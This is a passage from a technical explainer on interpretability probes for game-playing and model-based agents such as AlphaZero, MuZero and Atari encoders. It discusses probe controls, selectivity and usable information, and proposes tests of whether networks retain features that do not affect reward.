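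A probe must be scored on recordings that were not used to train it. A layer of AlphaZero's chess network holds 16,384 numbers, and with fewer labelled positions than that, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained on 80% of the episodes and tested on the rest, keeping whole episodes together because neighbouring frames look nearly the same. If one frame were in the training set and the next in the test set, a probe could score well by matching the two and repeating the label.

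### Accuracy, headroom and R²

An accuracy figure means little until one knows how well a guess would do. Suppose the vase is broken in 100 of 1,000 test frames. Always guessing "intact" is right 90% of the time without any latent state. If a probe is right 95% of the time, its chance-corrected accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.95 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.5,$$

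so it recovers half of the available headroom. If the vase were broken in only one frame in a hundred, the same performance would require an accuracy of 99.5%.

Even the corrected figure hides something that matters for side effects. A probe with 50 errors might find 50 of the 100 broken vases and raise no false alarms, or it might find 80 and raise 30 false alarms. The F1 score tells these apart:

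$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

The F1 for broken vases is 0.67 for the cautious probe and 0.76 for the other. Always guessing "intact" has an F1 of 0, despite being 90% accurate.

For a feature that varies continuously, such as how far someone has pushed the vase, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

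where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. If the true distances are 0, 10 and 20 centimetres and the probe predicts 2, 10 and 17, then $R^2 = 1 - 13/200 \approx 0.94$. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always giving the average, and a negative score means worse than that.

A perfect probe score applies only to the states that the experimenter probed. In an artificial test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to the transitions it used to look ahead. Probes on the encoded state stayed at an $R^2$ of 1 while the planner's reward fell. To find out whether an agent can foresee a broken vase, an experimenter therefore has to probe the latent states that the dynamics model predicts as well as those the encoder produces.

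### What each control rules out

A feature is decodable if a probe predicts it on held-out data better than suitable controls allow. Each control rules out a different mistake.

Training the same probe on the raw input shows how much the network contributes to the result. If the probe finds the vase just as well in the pixels, the encoder has only preserved that information. McGrath and colleagues found that many chess concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's inner layers than from its input, which suggests that the network computes them. For a feature that doesn't affect reward, preservation is itself an interesting result, so the raw-input score is more like an upper limit, and a much lower score on the encoder's output suggests that the encoder lost or scrambled the feature. When the vase is out of view, the current frame contains no information about it, so a probe that still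 succeeds is using information the network kept from earlier frames.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. This control is especially useful for features that don't affect reward. If probes for the vase score the same on a trained MuZero and an untrained copy, training has probably neither added nor removed that feature. If they score lower on the trained one, training has made the vase harder to find.

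A probe trained on shuffled labels shows what score to expect when there is nothing to learn. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained such a control and expressed every probe's error as a percentage of the control's error. In one test they gave two of their agents, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, only a single video frame at a time, which doesn't show how fast the cart and pole are moving. The error for velocity was about 130% of the control's, so the probe found no information about velocity. When they fed the true velocities into the network, the error dropped to between 1% and 2% of the control's. Velocity is instrumentally relevant here because balancing the pole depends on it.

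Shuffling the labels frame by frame can miss the leak between neighbouring frames, because it destroys the pattern that the probe would exploit. If all frames in an episode instead get the same random label, a probe that recognises episodes will score above chance, which reveals the leak.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) generalised this idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, from 45 categories, using the vector that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these categories, so a probe could predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

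A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network could have reached its score on the real task largely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way of limiting a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

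*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on whether a high score reflects the probe's own capacity. Outside language, the experimenter has to choose what replaces the word in the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

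The same control works for the parcel robot. The experimenter shuffles the vase labels among states in which the robot stands on the same square, and a probe that uses only the robot's position then does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The control doesn't account for other things that might correlate with a broken vase, such as the route the robot took, so breaking vases at random is safer.

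Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a reason to prefer simple probes. They argue that selectivity penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. Their argument depends on what a probe measures.

### Information that is there and information one can get at

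Mutual information, $I(F;Z)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $F$. Let $F$ be the vase's condition, $O$ the agent's observations and $Z$ the latent state that the encoder computes from them. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(F;Z) \le I(F;O).$$

If the vase is broken half the time and clearly visible, the observation contains one bit of information about whether it is broken. The latent state can contain at most that one bit, however long the agent trains. An encoder that maps different observations to different latent states keeps the whole bit, even if its loss has no term for vases.

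Yet probes often do better on later layers. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual blocks like MuZero's, and the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. The network had rearranged the information about what was in the picture so that a weighted sum could extract it, without adding any. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

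Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and measure how much $Z$ helps the best of them:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to F) = H_{\mathcal V}(F) - H_{\mathcal V}(F \mid Z).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(F)$ is the lowest average prediction loss without the latent state, and $H_{\mathcal V}(F \mid Z)$ is the lowest with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals $R^2$ multiplied by the feature's variance. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with processing. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information about an enemy's plans, but a reader without the key can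 use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on the type of probe. Suppose two numbers in the latent state are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the vase is broken when they have the same sign. Neither number is correlated with whether the vase is broken, so a linear regression on them has an $R^2$ of 0, but a probe that multiplies them is right every time.

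A probe's result gives a lower bound on how much information the latent state contains about a feature. If the vase's condition has one bit of uncertainty and the probe's average loss on new data is 0.3 bits, the latent state contains at least about 0.7 bits of information about it. A better probe can only raise that figure, so Pimentel and colleagues favour complex probes. They also point out that if the encoder keeps everything, the true amount of information is known in advance, which leaves the question of how easy it is to extract.

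Simple probes still have an advantage for an overseer, because a feature that a linear probe can find is easier to monitor than one that needs a large network and many labelled examples. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model, with simple vectors that depend only on the word. In theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech, but in six of eleven languages the probes' estimate of that information was no higher for BERT, because they had too little data to find it.

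### Probes, decoders and projections

Researchers also examine latent states with projections and decoders. Unlike a probe, a decoder trained together with the agent, as Dreamer's is, changes what the encoder keeps. Dreamer's decoder is part of the agent, so this effect is part of what one wants to study. Researchers have also added decoders to MuZero, but the modified agent may keep details that ordinary MuZero drops. Blocking the decoder's errors from reaching the encoder avoids this problem and makes the decoder a probe that outputs images. Those images can still be misleading, because a decoder trained mostly on images of whole vases may output a whole vase even when the latent state contains no information about it.

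Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which latent states vary most, without using labels. Researchers often plot the first two. A feature that accounts for little of the variation can be missing from such a plot and still be easy to decode. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed points from a square through an untrained network with 1,024 outputs. A linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. But the first two principal components held only about a quarter of the variation, and in their plot the square was folded over itself, so distant points landed together.

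Methods without labels have an advantage over probes for studying side effects, because a probe tests only for features that someone thought to label, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. McGrath and colleagues used one such method, matrix factorisation, to look for patterns in AlphaZero's layers that don't correspond to known chess concepts.

### The Atari study of 2019

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large test of this kind on Atari games. Atari 2600 games store their state in the console's 128 bytes of memory. Anand and colleagues used commented copies of the games' code to work out which bytes stored which variables in 22 games. This gave them 308 labelled variables, including the positions of players, ghosts and balls, the score, the clock, and which bricks remained in Breakout.

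"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" compares several ways of training an encoder without rewards or labels. Every encoder uses the same type of image network and turns a frame into 256 numbers. A variational autoencoder learns to rebuild the frame, and another network learns to predict the pixels of the next frame. Contrastive methods learn to tell which frames belong together in time. The paper's own contrastive method, ST-DIM, does this for small patches of the screen as well as for whole frames.

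After training they froze each encoder and fitted a linear probe for every variable. The probe had to choose among all 256 possible values of the byte. They used 35,000 frames for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, removed duplicates between the training and test sets, and left out variables that barely changed. These are the average F1 scores on frames from an agent that moved at random:

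| Representation | All variables | Positions of small objects |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value, no network | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Next-frame prediction | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Supervised network | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Anand and colleagues trained the supervised network's encoder and classifier together on the labels, rather than training a probe on frozen states. Its score of 0.82 therefore estimates what this architecture can achieve when it is trained to identify the features. The untrained network already closes 44% of the gap between the score from always guessing the most common value and 0.82. Without the untrained network for comparison, an experimenter might have taken the autoencoder's 0.40 as a sign that it had learned a good deal about the games.

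The pixel-predicting networks scored low on small objects, which fits the earlier calculation about the vase, and Anand and colleagues give the same explanation. Contrastive methods may represent other features poorly when one feature is enough to tell which frames belong together. In Boxing, the on-screen clock is enough, and contrastive predictive coding scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.04 for the vertical position of either boxer.

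None of these encoders learned from reward, so the table can't show what an agent keeps when it does. An appendix has more relevant evidence, from probes of agents trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy and a value function without a model of the environment. After 50 million training steps, probes of the PPO agents had an average F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for probes of an untrained network and 0.11 for always guessing the most common value, all on frames from the PPO agents' own play. The PPO agents scored higher than the untrained network in only one game, Tennis, with 0.66 against 0.25.

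The result does not establish that learning from reward erases features that don't matter for reward. Anand and colleagues call it preliminary and say that it needs thorough study with other policies and models. They also didn't sort the 308 variables by relevance, and many of them, such as the position of the ball in Breakout, are instrumentally relevant. The three largest drops came in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where the agents had scored zero or below and so had learned very little from reward. In Boxing, the PPO agent beat its opponent easily, yet the probes scored only 0.12. An agent may need to know only that the opponent is close and to the left, while the probe has to predict the exact byte value.

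### A successful linear probe is not proof of a linear representation

A good linear probe doesn't imply that the network represents the feature as a direction in its latent space, meaning an axis along which it organises its inputs. Researchers often make this inference, but in a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe on an untrained network reached an $R^2$ near 1 once the network had about 100 outputs. A weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

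One proposed check is to also run the prediction backwards, from the known features to the latent state. The reverse $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the latent state the known features explain. In the network with 1,024 outputs, it was about 0.2 without training. Training the network to report the two coordinates raised it to 0.78, and adding weight decay raised it to 0.99. The ordinary probe scored about 1 in all three cases.

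They then tested DINOv3, a large image model, on computer-drawn scenes with people and animals. A linear probe recovered the positions of the people and animals with an $R^2$ of 0.88, but these positions explained only 18% of the variation in the latent state, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another, the average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

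Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that if the next part of a transformer extracts a feature with a linear map, the feature has to lie along fixed directions. If the next part is nonlinear, a linear probe can fail. In their experiment, they trained a small transformer on modular division and gave it a nonlinear output network, which was right about 95% of the time. A linear probe on the same states was right only about 20% of the time. MuZero's dynamics model and Dreamer's actor are also nonlinear, so they could use a feature that a linear probe misses.

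A low reverse $R^2$ is no evidence that a reward-irrelevant feature is missing. The vase is a small part of the room, so it should explain little of the variation even in a latent state that encodes it perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures underrate such features. The drop between drawing styles is a bigger worry for an overseer, because a vase probe could score almost perfectly in the room where it was trained and fail under different lighting. A good score also doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Researchers test this by editing the latent state and observing the agent's behavior.

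## What have probes found in AlphaZero?

Probes have found many features in AlphaZero's network that earn no reward in themselves, but nearly all of them help it win games. The three main studies, two on chess and one on Hex, therefore provide evidence about instrumentally relevant features. They provide less direct evidence about reward-irrelevant features, by showing which features the network learns during training and which become hard to find in its later layers.

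### About 200 chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that computes a number from a chess position. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, including its scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats, and its total score for the position. The 93 include separate versions for each side and each phase of the game. They wrote another 116 themselves, mostly narrower ones, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once or how many isolated pawns a side has.

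The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the positions contained the concept, which left 50,363 training positions for the rarest one. Human games had the advantage that, unlike AlphaZero's own games, they did not change as it improved.

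The probes were linear and sparse. For a concept with value $c_n$ in position $n$, training minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^{\top}z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\right),$$

where $z_n$ holds the 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network produces. The $\lambda$ term penalises the absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero and makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents in the data. McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every concept, after each of the network's 20 residual blocks, and at many points in a training run of one million steps. For controls, they probed the raw input and trained probes to predict random numbers. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues also use the untrained network as a baseline, and report that the random-label probes scored zero everywhere.

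Probes could barely decode Stockfish's total score early in training. Their accuracy began to rise after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps they reached an $R^2$ above 0.75 ten blocks into the network. Many other concepts started to become easier to decode at around 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. AlphaZero's opening play also changed rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, going from treating all first moves alike to preferring the standard ones. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

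In the trained network, probe scores typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. Some, such as the score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, kept rising through the last block. This suggests that the network looks ahead a little even without the search.

Probes for these features score low on the raw input and the untrained network but high after training, which means that AlphaZero learned to compute them. Training encourages this because the features help predict the result. A feature that is irrelevant to reward doesn't help, so it can be in the latent state only because the input already contained it or because it is encoded along with something useful.

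### Concepts the probes missed

The probes could not decode every concept. Even at the best layer, they did poorly at predicting how many of a player's pawns stand on the same colour of square as that player's only bishop. Chess players care about this number because such pawns get in the bishop's way. Scores for a few other concepts stayed near zero throughout. Most of the difficult concepts involved pawns.

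That result doesn't mean AlphaZero ignores pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty caused it, because there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe may need many weights to cover them. In a similar example they give, one group of 64 numbers marks the square of any queen that the player can capture. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger, and so miss capturable queens on other squares even though the network marks them too.

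The bishop concept is also hard to probe because whether a pawn counts depends on where the bishop stands, so no weighted sum of piece positions gives the right answer. A linear probe will fail unless the network has already combined the positions of the pawn and the bishop, even though the information is there.

A probe can therefore miss even a feature that matters to winning. A researcher who probed AlphaZero for a feature irrelevant to winning and found nothing would have to rule out the same explanations before concluding that the network had dropped it.

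### Why some scores fall in later layers

In well-trained networks, three of Stockfish's scores became easier to decode over the first few blocks and then much harder. They were threats, which rates attacks on pieces; material, which adds up the pieces' values; and imbalance, which compares each side's mix of pieces and, for example, gives credit for having both bishops. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information for some further calculation and then discard it, or may keep encoding it in a nonlinear form that their probes couldn't detect.

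The choice between them matters for irrelevant features. If AlphaZero discards even useful information once it has used it, it seems unlikely to keep a detail that was never useful. But if the information is still there in another form, the fall is weak evidence of what the network discards.

There is fairly good evidence that the late layers still contain the information needed to calculate these scores. A simple count of one side's material, with 1 point for a pawn and up to 9 for a queen, was decodable at every layer. McGrath and colleagues also followed a single number in the network that responds to opposing pawns in the centre, and found that it responded to much the same pattern in all 20 layers. The residual connections make this kind of copying easy. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a later study of AlphaZero, tested simple concepts about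 pieces and reached an accuracy of 0.99 in the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value parts, and 0.95 inside the value part.

Stockfish's threat score is a function of the position, so a layer that preserves the square of every piece also preserves the score. A linear probe could fail to extract it, but a sufficiently complex probe would succeed. None of these results establishes that the layers preserve every piece's square, and McGrath and colleagues used only linear probes. An obvious next step would be to train a nonlinear probe on the same layers.

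A failed linear probe can be misleading, as it was for Othello-GPT, a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes for the contents of the board had high error rates, while small neural networks used as probes reduced the error to 1.7%. According to *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked if they predicted whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour depends jointly on whose piece it is and which side is to move, so a linear probe for colour fails for the same reason as in the earlier example, where the vase was broken if two numbers had the same sign.

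That remedy wouldn't help with AlphaZero, because its input already shows the board from the side of the player to move. But another description of threats or material may fit the late layers better, as some of McGrath and colleagues' own results suggest. Stockfish's material score became harder to decode in later layers, while the plain difference in piece count became easier. The Stockfish score adjusts for the position, and AlphaZero may adjust differently. Similarly, probes did well on whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, but less well on Stockfish's overall score for threats.

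The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score also form a pattern. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is complete. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the captures that could follow. The probe's errors can therefore come from a difference in how the two systems evaluate a position, rather than from information missing in AlphaZero's network.

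In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a chess-playing transformer with 18 layers and 270 million parameters, which reads the position as a line of text. Probe accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre was as high as 85% in early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper ones. They searched for directions in the network's activations, using methods that included logistic regression, so the same two explanations remain possible.

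On balance, re-encoding and disagreement with Stockfish explain the fall in probe accuracy in AlphaZero at least as well as deletion does, so the fall is not good evidence that the network erases information it no longer needs.

### Patterns without names

McGrath and colleagues also used matrix factorisation to look for patterns that nobody had labelled. In each layer, every square of the board has 256 non-negative numbers. The method approximates them as a weighted sum of 36 recurring patterns, or factors, where each weight shows how strongly a factor is present on that square. Repeating this for all 20 blocks gave 720 factors.

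Some of the factors made sense to a chess player. One in the first block shows diagonal moves of up to three squares. Longer moves appear only in later blocks, because each step of the network's calculation passes information only between neighbouring squares. Another factor, in the third block, counts how many of the opponent's pieces can reach each square. These features are also instrumentally relevant.

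Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. Some could represent irrelevant details, but the method isn't well suited to finding them. It chooses the 36 patterns that best reproduce the activations as a whole, so it could leave out a detail that accounts for very little of the activity, even if a probe could decode it.

### Hex, and cells that are not worth filling

Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style agent that Andy Jones had trained to play Hex on a 9×9 board. Its network is much smaller than DeepMind's, with eight layers of 512 neurons, but the agent won 92% of its games as black against MoHex, a strong conventional program.

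They tested for nine concepts. Seven are patterns that help a player connect stones or stop the opponent from doing so. In a bridge, for example, two stones share two empty neighbouring cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the stones. The other two concepts are kinds of cell that neither player should fill. One is the dead cell, whose colour can't affect the result. The other is the captured cell. If the opponent fills it, the player can reply with a move that makes it dead.

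For each concept they generated 2,500 boards. The negative examples had the same number of stones as the positive ones, but with the stones of the pattern scattered at random. For the control task behind their selectivity scores, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but stones that were neighbours no longer are, so the patterns have no meaning in Hex.

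Selectivity was high for most of the connection patterns. The layer where a pattern was easiest to decode depended on how soon the pattern mattered. Probes did best in the final layers when completing a bridge would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when the bridge was useful but not yet decisive. Lovering and colleagues suggest that immediate wins may require information from the whole board, which takes more layers to assemble, or that they feed directly into the choice of move. Either way, probing only the last layer would underestimate what the network represents.

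Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could act on each concept, using 100 boards per concept. On the boards for connection patterns, the agent would lose unless it replied correctly. By the end of training, it could use all seven patterns to win. The search usually found the right moves before the probes improved, as expected when the network learns by imitating the search. The network can't learn a feature this way if the feature never changes which moves are good.

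The agent did worse with dead and captured cells. It filled such a cell in 25% of the tests, and the probes had lower selectivity for these two concepts. Lovering and colleagues think the agent may not avoid wasting a move when the result is safe, since AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one. In one endgame that the agent had virtually won, it gave nearly every move an estimated value above 0.98, and it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

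This result is the closest these studies come to showing that a feature is harder to decode when it matters less to reward. In a close game, a player who recognises a dead cell can avoid wasting a decisive move on it. In a game that is already won, the player can fill the cell and still win, so whether it is dead does not affect the result.

The lower scores may have other explanations. It is hard in general to determine whether a cell is dead, because that can depend on the whole board, though Lovering and colleagues used simple patterns for which it is easy. Selectivity also varies for reasons unrelated to reward. Ladders, which are patterns that run along the edge, had low selectivity even though the probes found them easily, perhaps because they can occur in so few places that the control probes did well too. A better comparison would keep the pattern fixed and change only how much the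 game's outcome depends on it.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's own search

To find chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, Schut and colleagues compared good and bad continuations in AlphaZero's search tree, since they couldn't start from a list of human concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes the method as a search for the simplest direction in the latent space that separates good continuations from bad ones.

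Let $z_t^+$ be the latent state $t$ moves into the line that AlphaZero prefers, and $z_t^-$ the latent state at the same depth in a line that it rates lower. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top}z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The concept is therefore stronger throughout the preferred line. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece. Schut and colleagues ignore pairs of lines with similar values because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

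A toy example shows what this does to irrelevant features. Suppose the latent state has two numbers, one for how active White's pieces are and one for a detail that doesn't affect the result. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose also that the preferred line must score at least 1 point higher. If the preferred line is ahead by 2 in activity and the detail is the same in both lines, the smallest vector that meets this requirement is $(0.5, 0)$, which ignores the detail.

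Now suppose the detail happens to be higher by 3 in the preferred line. The smallest vector becomes $(0, 1/3)$, which puts all its weight on the irrelevant detail and none on activity. If we also compare the preferred line with a second bad line, where the detail is 3 higher than in the preferred line, the smallest vector is $(0.5, 0)$ again. Schut and colleagues use several bad lines, branching off at different depths, to reduce noise of this kind.

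They then filter the vectors for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept is teachable, they train another AI agent on positions that exemplify it, and keep the concept only if the agent gets better at such positions faster than it otherwise would. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter keeps a concept only if it contains information from AlphaZero's games that is missing from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

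In one of the resulting positions, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn near Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

They tested four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, to see whether people could learn such concepts. The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in positions with the same concepts, and then tried new positions. They agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its choices. The group was small, and comparing scores before and after can't fully separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The result is still reasonable evidence that some of the vectors correspond to something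 strong players can understand and use.

Schut and colleagues' method filters out irrelevant features at every stage, so its results aren't evidence about them. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and free of irrelevant information. The inequality picks out what distinguishes good play from bad, and the teachability filter rejects whatever doesn't help another agent to play. If any vectors for irrelevant details passed the first stage, they would probably be among the 97.6% that failed the second. Those rejected vectors may be a good place to start looking for such details, although many may be noise.

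To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions in which the latent states varied in the journal version of their study. They used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. The latent states varied in more directions for AlphaZero's games, both in the last shared layer and in the policy part of the network, even though the input positions themselves varied in fewer directions. Schut and colleagues treat the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. But the count includes directions whether or not they are useful, so some could represent details with no effect on the result.

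### A clean test in Hex

The colour of a stone in a dead cell is irrelevant to reward in the full sense, and it would be easy to probe for. None of the three studies did so, and no other study of AlphaZero appears to have. Lovering and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a pattern with a dead cell is on the board, not the colour of a stone that fills one.

An experimenter could generate pairs of boards that differ only by swapping a black stone and a white stone, both in dead cells. Each side has the same number of stones on both boards, and any further moves lead to the same result. A probe would predict the colour of the stone in one of these cells. For comparison, a second probe would do the same on boards where that cell is not dead.

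The first layer of Jones's network can hardly treat dead and live cells differently. It adds up fixed weights for each stone, which depend only on the stone's cell and colour, so a stone contributes the same amount whether or not the surrounding stones have made its cell dead. The layer also has 512 neurons for only 162 inputs (81 cells in two colours), which is ample capacity to keep the colour of every stone. If the network discards the colour of stones in dead cells, it has to do so in later layers, after it has computed that the colour doesn't matter.

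Suppose the probes score 99% for both live and dead cells in the first layer. If they score 95% for live cells and 60% for dead ones in the last layer, the network has made the irrelevant colour much harder to find. If they score 95% for both, it has kept the colour easy to find even though nothing depends on it. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show how much of any drop in accuracy comes from the architecture. The experiment should be practical to run, since the study by Lovering and colleagues took about 24 hours on a graphics card and their code is public.

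### A clean test in chess

AlphaZero's chess input contains even more material for such a test. Of its 119 planes, 98 describe the seven previous boards. Those boards can matter for draws by repetition, and the most recent one shows whether a pawn has just advanced two squares and may be captured *en passant*. But after a capture or a pawn move, no earlier position can occur again. Earlier boards then have no bearing on the result beyond a possible *en passant* capture on the next move and facts the current input already records, such as castling rights.

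Suppose White moves a knight and then a bishop in some games, and the bishop and then the knight in others, with the same reply from Black in between. Black then moves a pawn, and the games continue identically. Two moves later, the current board, castling rights and counters are the same in both cases, but the input still includes the earlier boards. Researchers could train a probe to predict which piece moved first. The current position doesn't reveal the order, so any score reliably above 50% would mean that the latent state had kept information about the move order, even though it no longer matters.

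The total move count, which has its own input plane, would be even simpler to test. It affects the result only if a game approaches the maximum length, which McGrath and colleagues set at 512 turns, counting each player's turns separately. An experimenter could take one position and change only this number. The pieces would then stay the same, so a probe could not predict the move count from how many are left, as it could in ordinary games.

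The limited evidence suggests that AlphaZero gains little from receiving past boards. McGrath and colleagues report that including them improves its play only marginally. Leela Chess Zero, a similar chess engine, also normally receives them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used a version of Leela further trained to play from the current board alone, which performed as well as the original. A network that can play equally well without past boards might still store them when it receives them, so neither result shows whether AlphaZero stores them.

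McGrath and colleagues came close to measuring this directly. They calculated how strongly individual numbers in the network vary with each part of the input across 1.4 million positions. Their published pictures show only the 12 planes for the pieces on the current board. The other planes would be difficult to interpret anyway, because consecutive boards are nearly the same, so a number that depends on the current board will also appear to depend on the previous one. Reaching the same board by a different order of moves avoids this problem.

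Whether the network represents features that do not affect reward matters less for overseeing AlphaZero than for overseeing MuZero or Dreamer. AlphaZero's search tree keeps the exact position, including stones in dead cells, even if the network does not represent them.

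## What do MuZero's latent states keep?

Researchers have mostly studied MuZero's latent states by plotting how the states are arranged or by training decoders to turn them back into images of the game. Nearly everything they looked for in these plots and images affects reward. The closest evidence about features that do not affect reward comes from other agents.

### A map of position and velocity

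In the control problem MountainCar, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive it straight up the hill to the goal, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on this problem with a latent state of only four numbers, so that a three-dimensional PCA plot could show most of its content.

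The trained encoder mapped the grid of positions and velocities to a curved sheet, stretched in some places and squeezed in others. MuZero had recovered most of the true state, although it was trained to predict only rewards, values and policies. Low-value states lay towards one side of the sheet and high-value states towards the other. Two states can have almost the same position and velocity but very different values, for example if the car is just fast enough to reach the top in one and will roll back in the other. The encoder placed such states far apart. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the encoder puts states close together when the car can get quickly from one to the other.

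Position and velocity both determine how soon the car reaches the goal, so MuZero could not predict the value without them. Recovering them from its latent states is therefore little evidence about whether it keeps features that never affect reward.

The small latent state also left little room for anything else. MuZero rescales each latent state so that its smallest element is 0 and its largest is 1:

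$$s_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{s - \min(s)}{\max(s) - \min(s)}.$$

For example, $(2, 5, 3, 1)$ becomes $(0.25, 1, 0.5, 0)$. Apart from the choice of which elements are 0 and 1, only two numbers can vary freely, and MountainCar has two variables to record. In a latent state of thousands of numbers, the rescaling leaves almost all of them free to vary.

A simple extension would add a third variable to the observation, such as the colour of a flag at the goal. De Vries and colleagues also trained agents with eight-number latent states. If a probe could recover the colour from those states but not from the four-number ones, lack of room would explain its absence from the smaller ones better than lack of relevance.

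### Predicted states in a region of their own

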